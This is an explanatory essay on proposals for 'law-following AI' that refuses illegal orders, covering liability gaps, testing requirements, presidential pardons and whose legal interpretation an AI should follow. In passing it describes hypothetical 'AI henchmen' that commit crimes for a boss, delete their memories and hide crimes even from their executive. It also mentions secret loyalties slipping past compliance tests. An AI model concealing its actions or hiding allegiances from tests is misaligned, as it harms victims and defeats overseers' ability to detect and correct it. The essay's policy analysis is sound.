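*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI systems to refuse illegal orders while otherwise staying loyal to the person they work for. It contrasts them with "AI henchmen", which would break the law whenever that served their boss but avoid crimes that might get the boss into trouble.

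Human accomplices fear prison, and prosecutors can offer them lighter sentences in exchange for testimony. Neither the threat of prison nor a plea deal would sway AI accomplices. They could also delete their memories, and could hide crimes even from the executive they served, who could then truthfully deny knowing about them.

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who permanently damages an inmate's eyesight by forging a doctor's note to deny him medicine. The inmate could sue a human warden, but if the warden were an AI, he might have nobody to sue, because the AI isn't a person and the state may be immune.

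They therefore doubt that punishment afterwards is enough. Investigators may fail to detect the crime or prove what caused the harm, and companies can arrange their finances so that they never pay. Where the stakes are highest, such as in the army or the police, they want AI systems tested for whether they obey the law before a government may use them. They are less sure what to require of private companies, because strict licensing could restrict innovation and personal freedom. As a milder step, they suggest requiring developers to disclose which laws their AI follows and how reliably.

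A president can promise to pardon an officer for obeying an illegal order, but the order is still illegal. The promise therefore wouldn't change how an AI model trained to treat the law as binding responds, which would give the model an advantage over human officials. If the president and an allied executive both relied on such a model, it would restrain the executive too.

It is hard to decide whose interpretation of the law an AI should follow. In February 2025 Trump ordered executive branch employees to follow his and the attorney general's interpretations. An AI system that also followed them would almost never refuse him. To constrain him, it would have to give priority to the courts, and its designers would have to decide what it should do before a court had ruled.

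*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that some actions are harmless when people do them but harmful when AI does them at enormous speed or scale, so legislators may never have banned them. Many laws also depend on intent, which is hard to apply to a machine. Tests of whether an AI obeys the law could miss a secret loyalty, as other tests have.

Law-following AI would also not prevent steps that are still legal, which may include secretly training a model to serve one person. If a law banned such training, a law-following AI would have a reason to refuse to help with it, a judge would have grounds to issue a search warrant, and an engineer could report it as a crime.
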